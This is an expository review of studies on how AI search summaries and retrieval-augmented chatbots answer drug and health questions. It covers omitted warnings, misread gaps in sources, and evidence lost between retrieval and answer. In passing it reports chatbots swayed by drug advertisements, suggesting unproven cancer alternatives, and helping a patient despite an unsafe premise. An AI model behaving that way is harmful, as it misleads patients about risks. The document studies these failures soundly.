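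Wong and colleagues call the opening sentence truthful on its own, which seems generous. Epidemiologists do write "increased risk" when they mean only that two things occur together, but in ordinary English, a drug that "can increase the risk" of cancer causes some cancers. Read that way, the sentence makes an unproven claim and belongs nearer to the errors in the table above. Whether an answer is wrong or only misleading can therefore depend on how the reader understands its wording.

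A better answer would be only a little longer: "Some studies have found slightly more colon cancer in people who took antibiotics, but these studies can't show that the antibiotics caused it. Don't stop a course without talking to whoever prescribed it."

The rest of the study is less relevant to drugs, because vaccines are the only medicines among the 28 procedures. The systems are also old by now, since Perplexity was running on a version of Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. Researchers have since tested newer systems, and some have tested questions about drugs directly.

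### Tests published in 2026

Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026, and Google showed a summary for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which physicians wrote a marking scheme for each question. An answer might gain seven points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose eight for advising a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The language model GPT-4.1 did the marking.

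The summaries earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and false statements for only 11%. The physicians wrote their marking schemes with longer chatbot answers in mind, so the completeness score is probably harsh on summaries of fewer than 300 words. The score is also less certain because an AI did the marking, and *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* reports that AI judges and clinicians disagree about completeness. But the gap is large, and the main conclusions held when the researchers looked only at shorter questions.

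Some faults were false or potentially harmful claims rather than omissions. For 2,065 of the questions, the physicians had named a particular claim of this kind to watch for, and 22.2% of the summaries made it. For one question, the claim to avoid was that blood tests every two weeks are enough for a drug that can become toxic within days.

The audit also found that summaries without citations scored about as well as those with them, which complicates the account of how qualifications disappear. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may write partly from its training and attach sources afterwards, though they can't confirm this. If so, better search alone would not restore the missing warnings.

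Wording can also affect whether a summary appears at all. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that one appeared for 64.7% of trending searches worded as questions and for 9.5% of the others. In January 2026, after an investigation by The Guardian, Google removed its summaries for certain searches about normal liver test results. Slightly reworded searches could still bring them up, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Google replied that the "vast majority" of its summaries are "factual and helpful", Search Engine Journal reports. But a factual summary of normal results can still mislead a patient if it leaves out that what counts as normal varies with age and sex.

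The clearest result about medicines comes from Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*. They asked Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini four questions about each of 20 oral cancer drugs, and compared the answers with fact sheets that a German university hospital uses in its care. Median accuracy was 100% for both chatbots, but median completeness was 61.1% for Copilot and 73.8% for Gemini.

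Both chatbots gave their most accurate but least complete answers to the question "Are there any precautions to take when taking [drug]?" A patient who checked every statement in those answers would have found almost no errors but still missed several precautions that the hospital gives its own patients. The chatbots' answers contained slightly more statements than the fact sheets did, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The researchers collected the answers in June 2024, and current versions of the chatbots may do better.

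Patients' own assumptions add to the difficulty. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 1,100 patient questions from an online forum, each based on a false or unsafe assumption that a clinician had corrected. In an example modelled on these, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red toe and asks how to remove a splinter. She needs someone to examine the foot, because infections spread quickly in people with diabetes. GPT-5 warned her about this but still explained how to remove the splinter.

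On 100 of the forum questions, GPT-5 corrected at least one false assumption in 88% of its answers but still supplied what the patient had asked for in 73%. When the researchers added a search that gave the model five passages per question, corrections fell to 75% and answers that went along with the assumption fell to 67%. The drop in corrections fits the argument of Wong and colleagues, but the slight drop in answers that went along with the assumption does not.

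Some material that an assistant reads has a commercial purpose. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians, in which a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (Simon Fraser University, 2026) reports that six chatbots answering common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. If an assistant quoted a page written by a clinic that sells stem cell treatment, a patient would want to know who wrote it, even if each quoted sentence were true.

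A more widely reported audit, by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues in *BMJ Open*, tested chatbots from February 2025 on topics that attract misinformation. According to HealthDay (2026), about 30% of the answers lacked full context and 19.6% were inaccurate or misleading. When asked about alternatives to chemotherapy, chatbots often warned that these were unproven and then suggested some, including herbal remedies and special diets.

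### Should assistants write answers at all, and how literally?

Wong and colleagues consider the view that search companies should send patients to trusted health sites instead of writing answers. They agree that an ordinary search engine is better than the systems they tested. But patients already turn to AI, which suggests that links weren't meeting their needs. Many people also lack the time or training to combine information from several dense documents. Eventually, an assistant could take a patient's records into account too.

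The point about dense documents holds for medicines, since few patients could weigh up the conflicting studies of PPIs and dementia on their own. Links don't remove the effect of wording either, since someone who types "why are PPIs dangerous" into an ordinary search engine will mostly get pages about dangers. But links do let the reader see a fact in context. Agnoli and colleagues also found that Google's top five links came from universities and governments more often than the summaries' sources did, although the difference in quality was small.

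The reply that patients already use AI is weaker. It is a reason to improve the tools people choose, but it doesn't justify showing a summary to someone who only wanted links. As a compromise, Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google switch off the summaries, or have them refer the user to a doctor, when a question is too complex or risky. That seems sensible for a question such as whether to stop a blood thinner before an operation.

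Others would say that an assistant should answer only what the user asked. A patient who searches for complications may already know the benefits, and unrequested information can be patronising and tiring to read. Wong and colleagues reply that people tend to look for health information that confirms their existing views, and that even good health literacy doesn't fully prevent this. In experiments, showing people material that goes against their preference has reduced the bias. Experts who want literal answers can use separate tools for searching the scientific literature.

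Dividing users into patients and experts is too simple, because physicians often ask about specialties other than their own. The evidence on bias shows that literal answers have a downside, but not that an assistant will add the right information. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking a question's assumptions poorly makes answers to ordinary questions worse. Sambara and colleagues did not measure how often models correct patients who were already right.

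Adding more text can also make the warning easy to miss. Physicians reviewed ten GPT-5 answers that corrected a false assumption, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians with ChatGPT on real questions about drug treatment. The physicians outperformed ChatGPT with a median of 77 words against its 186, presumably by choosing what to include.

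A reasonable rule is to volunteer a fact if it could change what the reader does. The length of the pantoprazole trial could change the decision of anyone planning ten years of treatment, and stating it takes only four words, "over about three years". The assistant can add them only if the model received the trial's length along with its result, or learned it in training.

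## Safety facts missing from the sources

When an assistant's search finds nothing about a harm, the assistant may answer that there is "no known risk", which can mean three different things.

### What "no known risk" can mean

Semaglutide lowers blood sugar and appetite by imitating a gut hormone. Its maker sells it as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for obesity. A patient might ask whether it causes suicidal thoughts.

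The sources an assistant searches may not discuss the question. For years, Wegovy's US label carried a warning about suicidal thoughts and Ozempic's did not, although both drugs have the same active ingredient. The FDA (2026) explains that weight-loss drugs carry such warnings because of reports about older medicines. An assistant that retrieved only Ozempic's label could honestly have told a patient only that this label doesn't mention suicidal thoughts.

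Researchers may also have looked for harm and found no evidence of it. By January 2024, the FDA had reviewed trials, observational studies and reports of suspected side effects without finding a link (FDA, 2024). But it had seen so few cases, among both users and comparison groups, that it could not rule out a small risk.

Showing that a drug doesn't cause a particular harm takes much more data. By January 2026 the FDA had combined 91 placebo-controlled trials of semaglutide and related drugs, with 107,910 patients, and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. In insurance claims from 2.2 million people with diabetes, it found no more self-harm among those starting these drugs than among those starting a different type of drug. It then asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. But the announcement gives no confidence interval, so readers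 can't tell how small a risk the trials could have detected.

The same distinction matters for the ten-year question about heartburn drugs. Omeprazole's US label warns about bone fractures with long-term use but doesn't mention dementia. About 20 studies have looked for a link to dementia, with conflicting results, but someone who read only the label might conclude that nobody suspects one.

### Whether models notice that a source is incomplete

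In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell what it means when a text leaves something out. They showed a model text that didn't mention the thing asked about, and varied whether the text was complete. For example, if a condition isn't on a list of exclusions, the right answer to whether it is excluded is "no" when the list is complete and "unknown" when the list is only a sample.

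The main test used 2,500 invented pairs in which the question and the facts stayed the same. Without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" from inadequate evidence 41% of the time, Qwen3.5-9B 37% and Gemma-4-12B 76%. The models did worst when they had to infer from the type of source that it was incomplete. In the four main set-ups, none got more than 28% of those cases right. Retrieval-augmented assistants are often in this position, because the top few passages from a search are a partial source and may not be labelled as one.

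The researchers also tested the models on real drug labels, asking about a label's warnings as a whole but showing only one subsection. Haiku correctly answered "unknown" in only 41% of cases, and Gemma in 11%. Qwen always did, but it was overcautious and usually gave the same answer even with the full section. All three got every subsection case right once the researchers spelled out the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The same prompt didn't solve the problem in general, since Gemma still wrongly answered "no" from almost every partial list of conference papers.

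A model that passes this test has still only determined what one document contains. The complete warnings section of Ozempic's label would support the answer "this section doesn't mention suicidal thoughts", but not "semaglutide doesn't cause them".

### How the LABEL study compared benefits with safety facts

In *LABEL* (November 2026), Rayeed, Stewart and Ma measured how often the sources omit safety facts about 574 drugs. For each drug, they drew three indications and three contraindications at random from PrimeKG, a database that links drugs to diseases. This gave 1,722 facts of each kind.

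They then collected each drug's Wikipedia article, 40 PubMed abstracts about it and, for the 472 drugs that had one, its US label. A program searched each text for the disease's name or an accepted alternative. "Juvenile diabetes" counted as a mention of type 1 diabetes, but "diabetes" alone did not.

A drug's fame could easily distort a comparison of how well sources document benefits and dangers. Aspirin has a long Wikipedia article and thousands of papers, so a text about aspirin is more likely to contain any given fact about the drug. If a sample included the uses of famous drugs and the dangers of obscure ones, benefits would look better documented for that reason alone. Rayeed and colleagues therefore compared each drug's indications with its own contraindications.

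They summarised the comparison as an odds ratio. The odds that a text mentions a fact are the share of facts mentioned divided by the share not mentioned. Wikipedia mentioned 20.3% of the indications, so the odds were 0.203/0.797, or about 0.255. It mentioned 9.8% of the contraindications, so the odds were about 0.109. Dividing the odds for indications by the odds for contraindications gives 2.35, but this calculation pools all the drugs.

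To keep the comparison within each drug, count its mentioned indications (a), unmentioned indications (b), mentioned contraindications (c) and unmentioned contraindications (d). With n facts for each drug, the pooled ratio is:

OR = Σ(a × d / n) / Σ(b × c / n)

Here n is always six, so it cancels out. Three invented drugs show how the formula works.

| Invented drug | a | b | c | d | a × d | b × c |
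|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Less known | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Obscure | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 6 | 3 |

The odds ratio is 6/3, or 2. The obscure drug's article mentions none of the six facts, so it adds nothing to either total, and neither would an article that mentioned all six. A drug's fame can't create a gap between the two kinds of fact if it makes both equally easier to find.

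### What the texts contained

| Text searched | Indications mentioned | Contraindications mentioned | Within-drug odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed together | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |
| Whole US label | 23.7% | 22.9% | 1.05 |
| Label's own section for that kind of fact | 19.1% | 2.6% | 9.85 |

Wikipedia and PubMed mentioned benefits about twice as often as safety facts, while full drug labels mentioned both about equally. The labels contained 11.4% of the contraindications that were missing from both Wikipedia and PubMed. Obscurity therefore can't fully explain the gaps, because manufacturers had documented some of these contraindications.

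The percentages are low everywhere, partly because PrimeKG's disease names can be more specific than the ones doctors use. For example, it lists "adult-onset myasthenia gravis", a muscle-weakening disease, as a contraindication of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. The drug's label has a prominent warning about myasthenia gravis, which any clinician would consider sufficient, but the program didn't count it. This strict matching probably doesn't explain the gap between indications and contraindications. In a separate Wikipedia sample, accepting broader disease names would have added about 14 percentage points for indications and less than 2 for contraindications.

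A text can also mention a disease without any statement about whether the drug treats or endangers people who have it. Rayeed and colleagues had a language model read the matching sentences and checked its judgements against those of four people. When they counted only sentences that stated the right relationship, the odds ratio was 2.70 for Wikipedia, 2.09 for PubMed and 0.88 for whole labels.

The 2.6% for the label's contraindications section mostly reflects how the database uses the word "contraindication", and doesn't show that manufacturers leave prohibitions out. The four readers found that only 10% to 11% of the matching contraindication sentences forbade the drug. More than 80% were warnings, such as the increased risk of heart attack with the painkiller ketorolac. A label's contraindications section contains only formal prohibitions, and the other warnings appear elsewhere, so developers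 should index the whole label.

A more serious objection is that PrimeKG has about three times as many contraindications as indications, and a short article will mention a smaller share of a long list. The gap remained when the researchers statistically adjusted for list length. But when they grouped the facts by list length, Wikipedia's gap shrank from 13.9 percentage points for lists of three to five facts to 1.6 for lists of 13 or more, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. More than two-thirds of the sampled contraindications came from those long lists. The grouping is a rough check because a drug's four uses and 20 contraindications would fall in different groups and no longer be compared with each other. Still, list length probably explains some of the twofold gap.

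### Why searching for harms barely helped

Searching for harms directly helped only slightly when Rayeed and colleagues tested it. They first retrieved 40 abstracts per drug with a general search, then tried 20 from a search about treatment and 20 from a search for words such as "adverse", "toxicity" and "contraindicated". The share of contraindications mentioned rose from 10.2% to 11.4%. The share of indications rose more, from 23.3% to 26.3%, and the odds ratio stayed at 2.77.

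The second search found papers about safety, but they seldom name the existing conditions that make a drug dangerous. A paper on liver damage from a drug may describe the injury, the dose and the recovery without listing which patients should avoid the drug. Someone who asks "I have myasthenia gravis, can I take ciprofloxacin?" needs a source that connects the disease to the drug, which a general paper on toxicity may not do.

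The researchers read only abstracts, so the full papers would presumably have contained more safety facts. They didn't test guidelines or the edited drug databases that some clinical tools use. The result therefore applies best to assistants that search Wikipedia-like pages and abstracts. Better searching can't recover results that publication bias has kept out of the journals.

### What the models knew

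Rayeed and colleagues next tested what language models know without a search. They used five versions of Qwen2.5, an openly available model, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each question offered one correct disease and four random ones, so guessing would score 20%.

Accuracy on indications rose from 31.5% in the smallest version to 49.8% in the largest. Accuracy on contraindications rose only from 22.2% to 27.2%, not far above guessing. The researchers suggest that models do worse on safety facts because fewer of them appear in the training text. That is plausible, but they couldn't inspect that text. Missing text also can't be the full explanation, because among facts that Wikipedia mentioned, the largest version got 84.2% of the indications right but only 40.0% of the contraindications. An article usually opens with what a drug treats, while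 a warning may appear once in a long list.

Rayeed and colleagues also gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a passage about the drug, along with multiple-choice questions that had harder wrong answers and the option "Not enough information to tell". When the passage mentioned the correct disease, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points for contraindications and 11.1 for indications. They conclude that models use safety facts just as well as benefits when these are written down.

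The gains support that conclusion, but the final scores were much lower for contraindications than for indications. With the disease in the passage, the three models averaged about 88% on indications and 46% on contraindications, and they declined to answer 42% of the contraindication questions. The wording may be partly responsible, because the question asked which patients must *not* take the drug, whereas most of the relevant sentences only warned of a risk. A model is arguably right not to conclude that a drug "must not be given" from a sentence saying that it "may increase the risk of heart attack".

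All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and multiple choice is easier than writing an answer unaided. Larger models may well know more contraindications, so the nearly flat line for Qwen2.5 may not continue at larger sizes.

### Sending safety questions to the label

Rayeed and colleagues propose using general text to answer questions about benefits and the drug's label to answer questions about safety, because labels contain the safety facts that other texts lack. They tried this on 346 contraindication questions, replacing the passage from Wikipedia and PubMed with one from the drug's whole label.

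| Does the label mention the condition? | Questions | Accuracy with general text | Accuracy with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 135 | 40.0% | 55.8% |
| No | 211 | 17.1% | 12.2% |

The label helped considerably when it mentioned the condition, but for 61% of the questions it didn't mention it. Across all the questions, including those about benefits, routing raised accuracy from 42.2% to 43.8%, which could be chance. Sending benefit questions to the label as well would have made those answers worse.

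The test was also easier than real use. The researchers already knew which questions were about safety, and they cut each passage from the label around any mention of the correct answer. In practice, a retriever has to find the right paragraph in a long label without being given the answer. The 15.8-point gain therefore shows how much the label can help once the relevant text has been found.

When the label doesn't answer a question, Rayeed and colleagues recommend that the assistant decline to answer and tell the user which source it checked. This is good advice, because labels can be wrong or slow to include new risks. In June 2025, after a review, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded that semaglutide can very rarely cause NAION, a loss of blood flow to the optic nerve that may permanently damage sight (EMA, *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect*, 2025).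 NAION may affect up to 1 in 10,000 users (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Eye disorder is a ‘very rare’ side effect of weight-loss drugs*).

The FDA did not require all drugs in the class to carry the warning until 9 November 2026, 17 months later, according to the FDA's *MedWatch Alert* (2026). It had reason to be cautious, because the trial analysis behind the decision included only 15 probable cases, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026). The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026) adds that people who take these drugs often have diabetes, obesity or high blood pressure, which raise the risk of NAION on their own. But an assistant that also searched European safety notices would have better served a patient who asked about sudden loss of vision during those 17 months.

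Wegovy's label, by contrast, carried a warning about suicidal thoughts from the drug's approval in 2021, but a larger FDA review later found no increased risk. An assistant should therefore give the label's date and check for newer safety announcements before treating a warning, or the lack of one, as settled.

### Whether long-term harms are missing too

The LABEL study doesn't distinguish harms that appear in the first week from those that appear after ten years, and nobody seems to have made the same within-drug comparison for long-term effects. The closest measurement concerns radiotherapy. Seah, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?*, asked seven models to list the side effects for 21 breast cancer patient profiles, most of them synthetic. They compared the lists with one that specialists had built from hospital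 consent forms.

Five small open models recalled 44% to 61% of the short-term effects but only 29% to 54% of the long-term ones, such as heart damage and second cancers. Two OpenAI models recalled more of the long-term effects than the short-term ones, at 79% versus 69% for GPT-5.3 and 82% versus 70% for o4-mini. These averages are inflated because they include tests in which the models chose from a list that already contained the right answers. When GPT-5.3 had to write its own list, it recalled 60% of all the effects.

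The reversal is a reason not to assume that every model neglects late harms. However, the late effects of breast radiotherapy are well established and doctors routinely list them on consent forms, while many drugs have no such list. The models in this study also answered without searching, so the results provide little evidence about what a retriever would find.

Researchers could adapt the LABEL design to compare how often texts mention a drug's early and late side effects. They would first need an agreed list of late effects for each drug, which for proton pump inhibitors would mean deciding whether to include dementia.

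## Evidence lost between the library and the answer

Even when the library describes a late harm, the reader learns of it only if the retriever selects the right passage and the model uses it. Most tests of medical assistants score only the final answer, so they can't show whether the retriever missed a warning or the model left it out. A few research groups have checked the two steps separately.

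### How to count what goes missing

Suppose experts decide that a good answer to the ten-year question needs six facts, and that eight passages in the library each support at least one of them. The retriever selects ten passages, including four of those eight. Two of the four give the same fact, that the pantoprazole trial lasted three years, so the four support only three of the six facts. The model uses two of those three facts and adds two others that it learned in training.

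| Measure | What it counts | In this invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the retrieved passages that are relevant | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Recall | Share of the library's relevant passages that the retriever found | 4 of 8, or 50% |
| Coverage | Share of the necessary facts that the retrieved passages support | 3 of 6, or 50% |
| Completeness | Share of the necessary facts that the answer contains | 4 of 6, or 67% |

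Completeness can be higher than coverage because the model also draws on its training. Coverage can be low despite high precision if the retrieved passages repeat one another. In *RAG-X*, Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026) found that 22% of the evidence retrieved by their best-performing medical system was redundant.

### The expert evaluation by Kim and colleagues

Kim and colleagues used measures like these in November 2025 to follow the evidence through a whole system. They took 100 questions that patients had sent to doctors on an online consultation platform and 100 modelled on the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each answered all 200 questions with and without a search. Each question had a reference answer divided into statements that a response had to include, 1,925 in total.

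Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgements. They compared every must-have statement with each of the 16 passages retrieved for its question and identified which passages the models had cited. They also checked 15,970 statements in the answers for errors and looked for each must-have statement in each answer.

The largest loss of evidence came during the search. Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, or about 3.5 of the 16 per question, and for 31% of the questions none were. The passages covered 33% of the must-have statements. Coverage was 40% for patients' questions but only 26% for the exam-style ones, whose long case histories seem to have made the search harder. For "Is poison ivy contagious between people?", the retriever found passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character in its answer.

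The 33% doesn't show how much of the missing material was in the library. The researchers couldn't calculate the retriever's recall because they had no practical way to count the relevant passages among tens of millions. Some must-have statements may have had no support anywhere in the library.

The models then overlooked much of the relevant evidence they received. Of the 3.5 relevant passages available for an average question, GPT-4o cited 1.8 and Llama 1.2. Both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones, with an average of 2.6 irrelevant passages per question for GPT-4o and 1.6 for Llama. Kim and colleagues report that coverage of must-have statements fell by nearly another 10% at this step.

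The next table shows the share of must-have statements that the answers contained, grouped by what happened to the passage that supported each statement. The "no search" columns show how often the same model included the same statements when it answered from training alone.

| Supporting passage | GPT-4o, no search | GPT-4o, search | Llama, no search | Llama, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
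| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

The search helped when the retriever found the right passage and the model cited it. Otherwise, the models left out facts they would have included without search, perhaps because the other passages interfered. A patient could therefore get a less complete answer from an assistant that searches than from the same model without search.

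Across all questions, the share of answers without a factual error fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama when the models searched. The share of answers containing every must-have statement fell by 2.5 percentage points for both models. The share of must-have statements included in the answers fell by 5.4 points for Llama but by only 0.4 for GPT-4o.

These declines are small. A drop of six percentage points is 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on what counted as an error, so chance may explain part of the drop. The results are better evidence that a standard search brought no overall benefit than that it did harm.

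In one error, GPT-4o with search answered 400 mg when asked for the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at one time. Several of the retrieved studies had used 400 mg as the standard single adult dose, but that doesn't make it the safest.

### Filtering passages and rewriting questions

Kim and colleagues tried two repairs. One was a filter, a separate model that removes irrelevant passages before the main model sees them. Models without training for this task did it badly, and GPT-4o kept only 32% of the relevant passages. A version of Llama trained on the experts' judgements did better but still kept only 66%.

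The other repair was to have the model draft an answer and search with that draft instead of the original question. A draft about heartburn drugs might mention "proton pump inhibitors", "fracture" and "vitamin B12", terms closer to the wording of medical papers than "Is it safe?". On one set of exam questions, the filter judged 32% of the retrieved passages relevant, up from 13%. The library evidently held relevant material that searches with the original wording had missed.

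The two repairs worked best together. Compared with no search, they raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 percentage points on MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance-exam questions, and by up to 8.2 on the harder MedXpertQA. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same two sets. It didn't improve on three other sets, where it already scored between 86% and 93%.

All of these were multiple-choice tests. Picking the right option shows that a model found one fact, but a patient taking a drug for years may need several. Kim and colleagues didn't repeat the experts' completeness check with the improved system, so it is unclear whether the repairs would bring back missing warnings.

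### Whether newer models lose less

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated the full step-by-step evaluation with the leading models of late 2026, though several studies from this year cover parts of it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a dermatology assistant that rewrites its query and searches again if it rates the evidence insufficient. Within three attempts, it rated the evidence sufficient for only 45.5% of 4,855 multiple-choice questions. On those questions, GPT-5's accuracy was 92.7% without the search and 93.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance, while the weakest model, Gemma 3, improved from 76.9% to 85.5%. The gains were larger on questions from case reports published after the models' training, at 3.4 percentage points for GPT-5 and 22.7 for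 Gemma 3. Searching seems to help most with facts the model could not have learned in training. But the comparison leaves out every question for which the search did not find enough evidence, so it probably overstates the benefit of retrieval.

*When Cases Get Rare* (2026) also found a benefit for strong models. It tested models on clinical questions about rare cases that guidelines don't cover, and GPT-5.2 scored about 82% when it could read retrieved case reports.

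Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a complete answer. In *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support*, Chen, Cui and Cao (2026) used the hard questions in HealthBench to test a system that searches eye-care guidelines. It scored 0.658 for accuracy, compared with 0.596 for GPT-5.2 alone, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its answers still need to be more complete.

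Newer models also miss facts when searching patient records, which is a different task from searching the literature. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), the best performer, Claude Opus 4.7, recalled 78% of the relevant facts, and GPT-5.4 recalled 72%.

The broadest comparison, *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026), tested five older open models on ten sets of health questions with four retrieval methods and four libraries. Retrieval usually changed the scores by only one or two points. Replacing expert sources such as PubMed abstracts with public ones such as Yahoo Answers changed them by less than two points in most settings.

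Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how poorly models use evidence. That may be right, but their scores would look much the same if neither library had supplied the necessary passages, and such passages were often missing from what was retrieved in the evaluation by Kim and colleagues. The Nourbakhsh scores for open-ended questions also relied largely on overlap in wording with a reference answer, which is a poor way to detect a missing warning.

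### A list cut off after 12 facts

In *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) isolated one cause of lost evidence more cleanly, with an experiment that changed only how many facts the model received. The facts came from PrimeKG, the database Rayeed and colleagues also used. PrimeKG stores each side effect of a drug as a separate entry, so the researchers knew exactly what the cut-off removed. Their main model was the open model Qwen3.5-35B.

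The questions were, for example, whether a given drug has a given side effect, and the correct answer to half of them was "yes". The median drug in PrimeKG has 43 listed side effects, and the longest list has 338. When retrieval was capped at 12 facts, the retrieved facts omitted the effect in question for 78% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes". This is close to what we would expect for the median drug, since 12 facts can cover only 28% of its 43 side effects.

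| What the model received | Accuracy on side effects |
|---|---|
| The question only | 72.5% |
| The question and at most 12 facts | 64.2% |
| The question and the complete list | 98.3% |

These figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on "yes" questions and "no" questions. The drop came from the "yes" questions. Across three types of question that could be answered from such lists, the model with the capped lists got 95% of the "no" questions right but only 48% of the "yes" questions. With complete lists it got 91% of each. It apparently took a missing entry to mean that the drug doesn't have the effect, the same mistake that Min and colleagues found with partial lists.

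Suppose a woman whose hair is thinning asks whether her new medicine could be the cause. If hair loss is thirtieth on the medicine's list of side effects and the assistant receives only the first 12, it may tell her no and cite those 12 in support.

Warning the model that the evidence might be incomplete raised accuracy by 14.2 points on one type of question and didn't help on the others. Du and colleagues conclude that the system has to retrieve the complete list.

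That advice is easier to follow with a database than with a library of articles. PrimeKG also served as the answer key, so the complete list always contained the correct answer, and the 98.3% result mostly shows that the model could look it up. An assistant searching articles has no comparable list for checking whether it has found every relevant passage about a drug. But if it keeps only the top few passages, it has the same weakness, and it will lose the most evidence about drugs with many documented harms.

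A model given more text won't necessarily use it. Du and colleagues also asked harder questions, such as whether the antibiotic vancomycin is contraindicated for a patient whose blood tests show severe kidney damage. In one setup, the model received a very long context containing the necessary facts for 98.2% of the 1,199 questions whose correct answer was "yes". It still got 463 of those wrong. The model did only slightly better with a much shorter, targeted selection. In tests by Sivakumar and colleagues, three small models answered 47% to 61% of guideline questions correctly when given the whole document, and 54% to 71% when given three retrieved passages.

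### Why small edited libraries do better

Three studies with small, expert-written libraries report more encouraging results. *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* (Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built on LiverTox, a US government reference on how medicines harm the liver. Three liver specialists graded answers to 25 questions without knowing which system had written each one.

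In *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model*, Hou, Gubili and colleagues (2026) compared nine general models with AboutHerbsAI, which answers from a New York cancer centre's articles on herbs and supplements. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) tested each of five models with and without access to a German guideline on mouth cancer.

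| System | Library | Correctness, with search vs without | Completeness, with search vs without |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiverTox assistant (GPT-4o) | 1,343 drug articles | 4.58 vs 3.64 out of 5 | 4.26 vs 3.50 out of 5 |
| AboutHerbsAI | 26 articles | 92.3% vs 61.5% for the best general models | 84.6% vs 88.5% for the most complete general models |
| Guideline system (GPT-5) | One guideline of 156 pages | 4.48 vs 4.18 out of 5 | Not compared |

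The LiverTox study gives the best evidence that search can make answers more complete. One of its examples is the heart drug amiodarone, which can cause lasting liver damage, including cirrhosis, in people who take it for a long time. Without search, GPT-4o also named liver cancer, which LiverTox doesn't support. With search, it described the chronic damage and left cancer out.

AboutHerbsAI was clearly correct more often than the general models, but the difference in completeness was only one article out of 26. The completeness ratings also don't seem to match the models' general ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the comparison, scored 88.5%, while the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three Llama models scored between 0% and 3.8%.

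In the German study, the share of answers containing a false or invented claim fell from 42% to 4% with the guideline, according to an AI judge. Average length fell from 484 words to 264. The shorter answers may have been better focused or may have left things out. Reviewers rated comprehensiveness only in an earlier round that compared different systems. In a later test of whether reviewers could recognise the answers written with the guideline, they were right 98.5% of the time.

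A likely reason the LiverTox study and the evaluation by Kim and colleagues disagree is that their systems had different amounts of text to search. Both used GPT-4o, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement. When a question named a drug, the LiverTox assistant searched only that drug's article. The articles average about six and a half segments and the assistant showed the model five, so for a typical drug the model would see most of the article. In the German study, the search found the right part of the guideline among its top five passages 92% of the time. The system that Kim and colleagues tested had to find 16 passages among tens of millions.

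The researchers also chose questions that their libraries could answer. Rao and colleagues picked drugs with extensive LiverTox articles, and Vollmer and colleagues wrote their questions from the guideline. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* shows that this choice can change the results. Adding a search of HIV guidelines slightly lowered the scores of two models overall. But when the study's researchers excluded questions for which the models had said the guidelines lacked the information, the search helped Llama-3.1-8B on complex questions, though it still hurt on simple ones.

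The marking also favoured the search. The liver specialists used LiverTox as their answer key and counted any statement absent from it as invented, so a model could lose marks for a true fact from another source. In the German study, the reference answers came from the same guideline that the search supplied.

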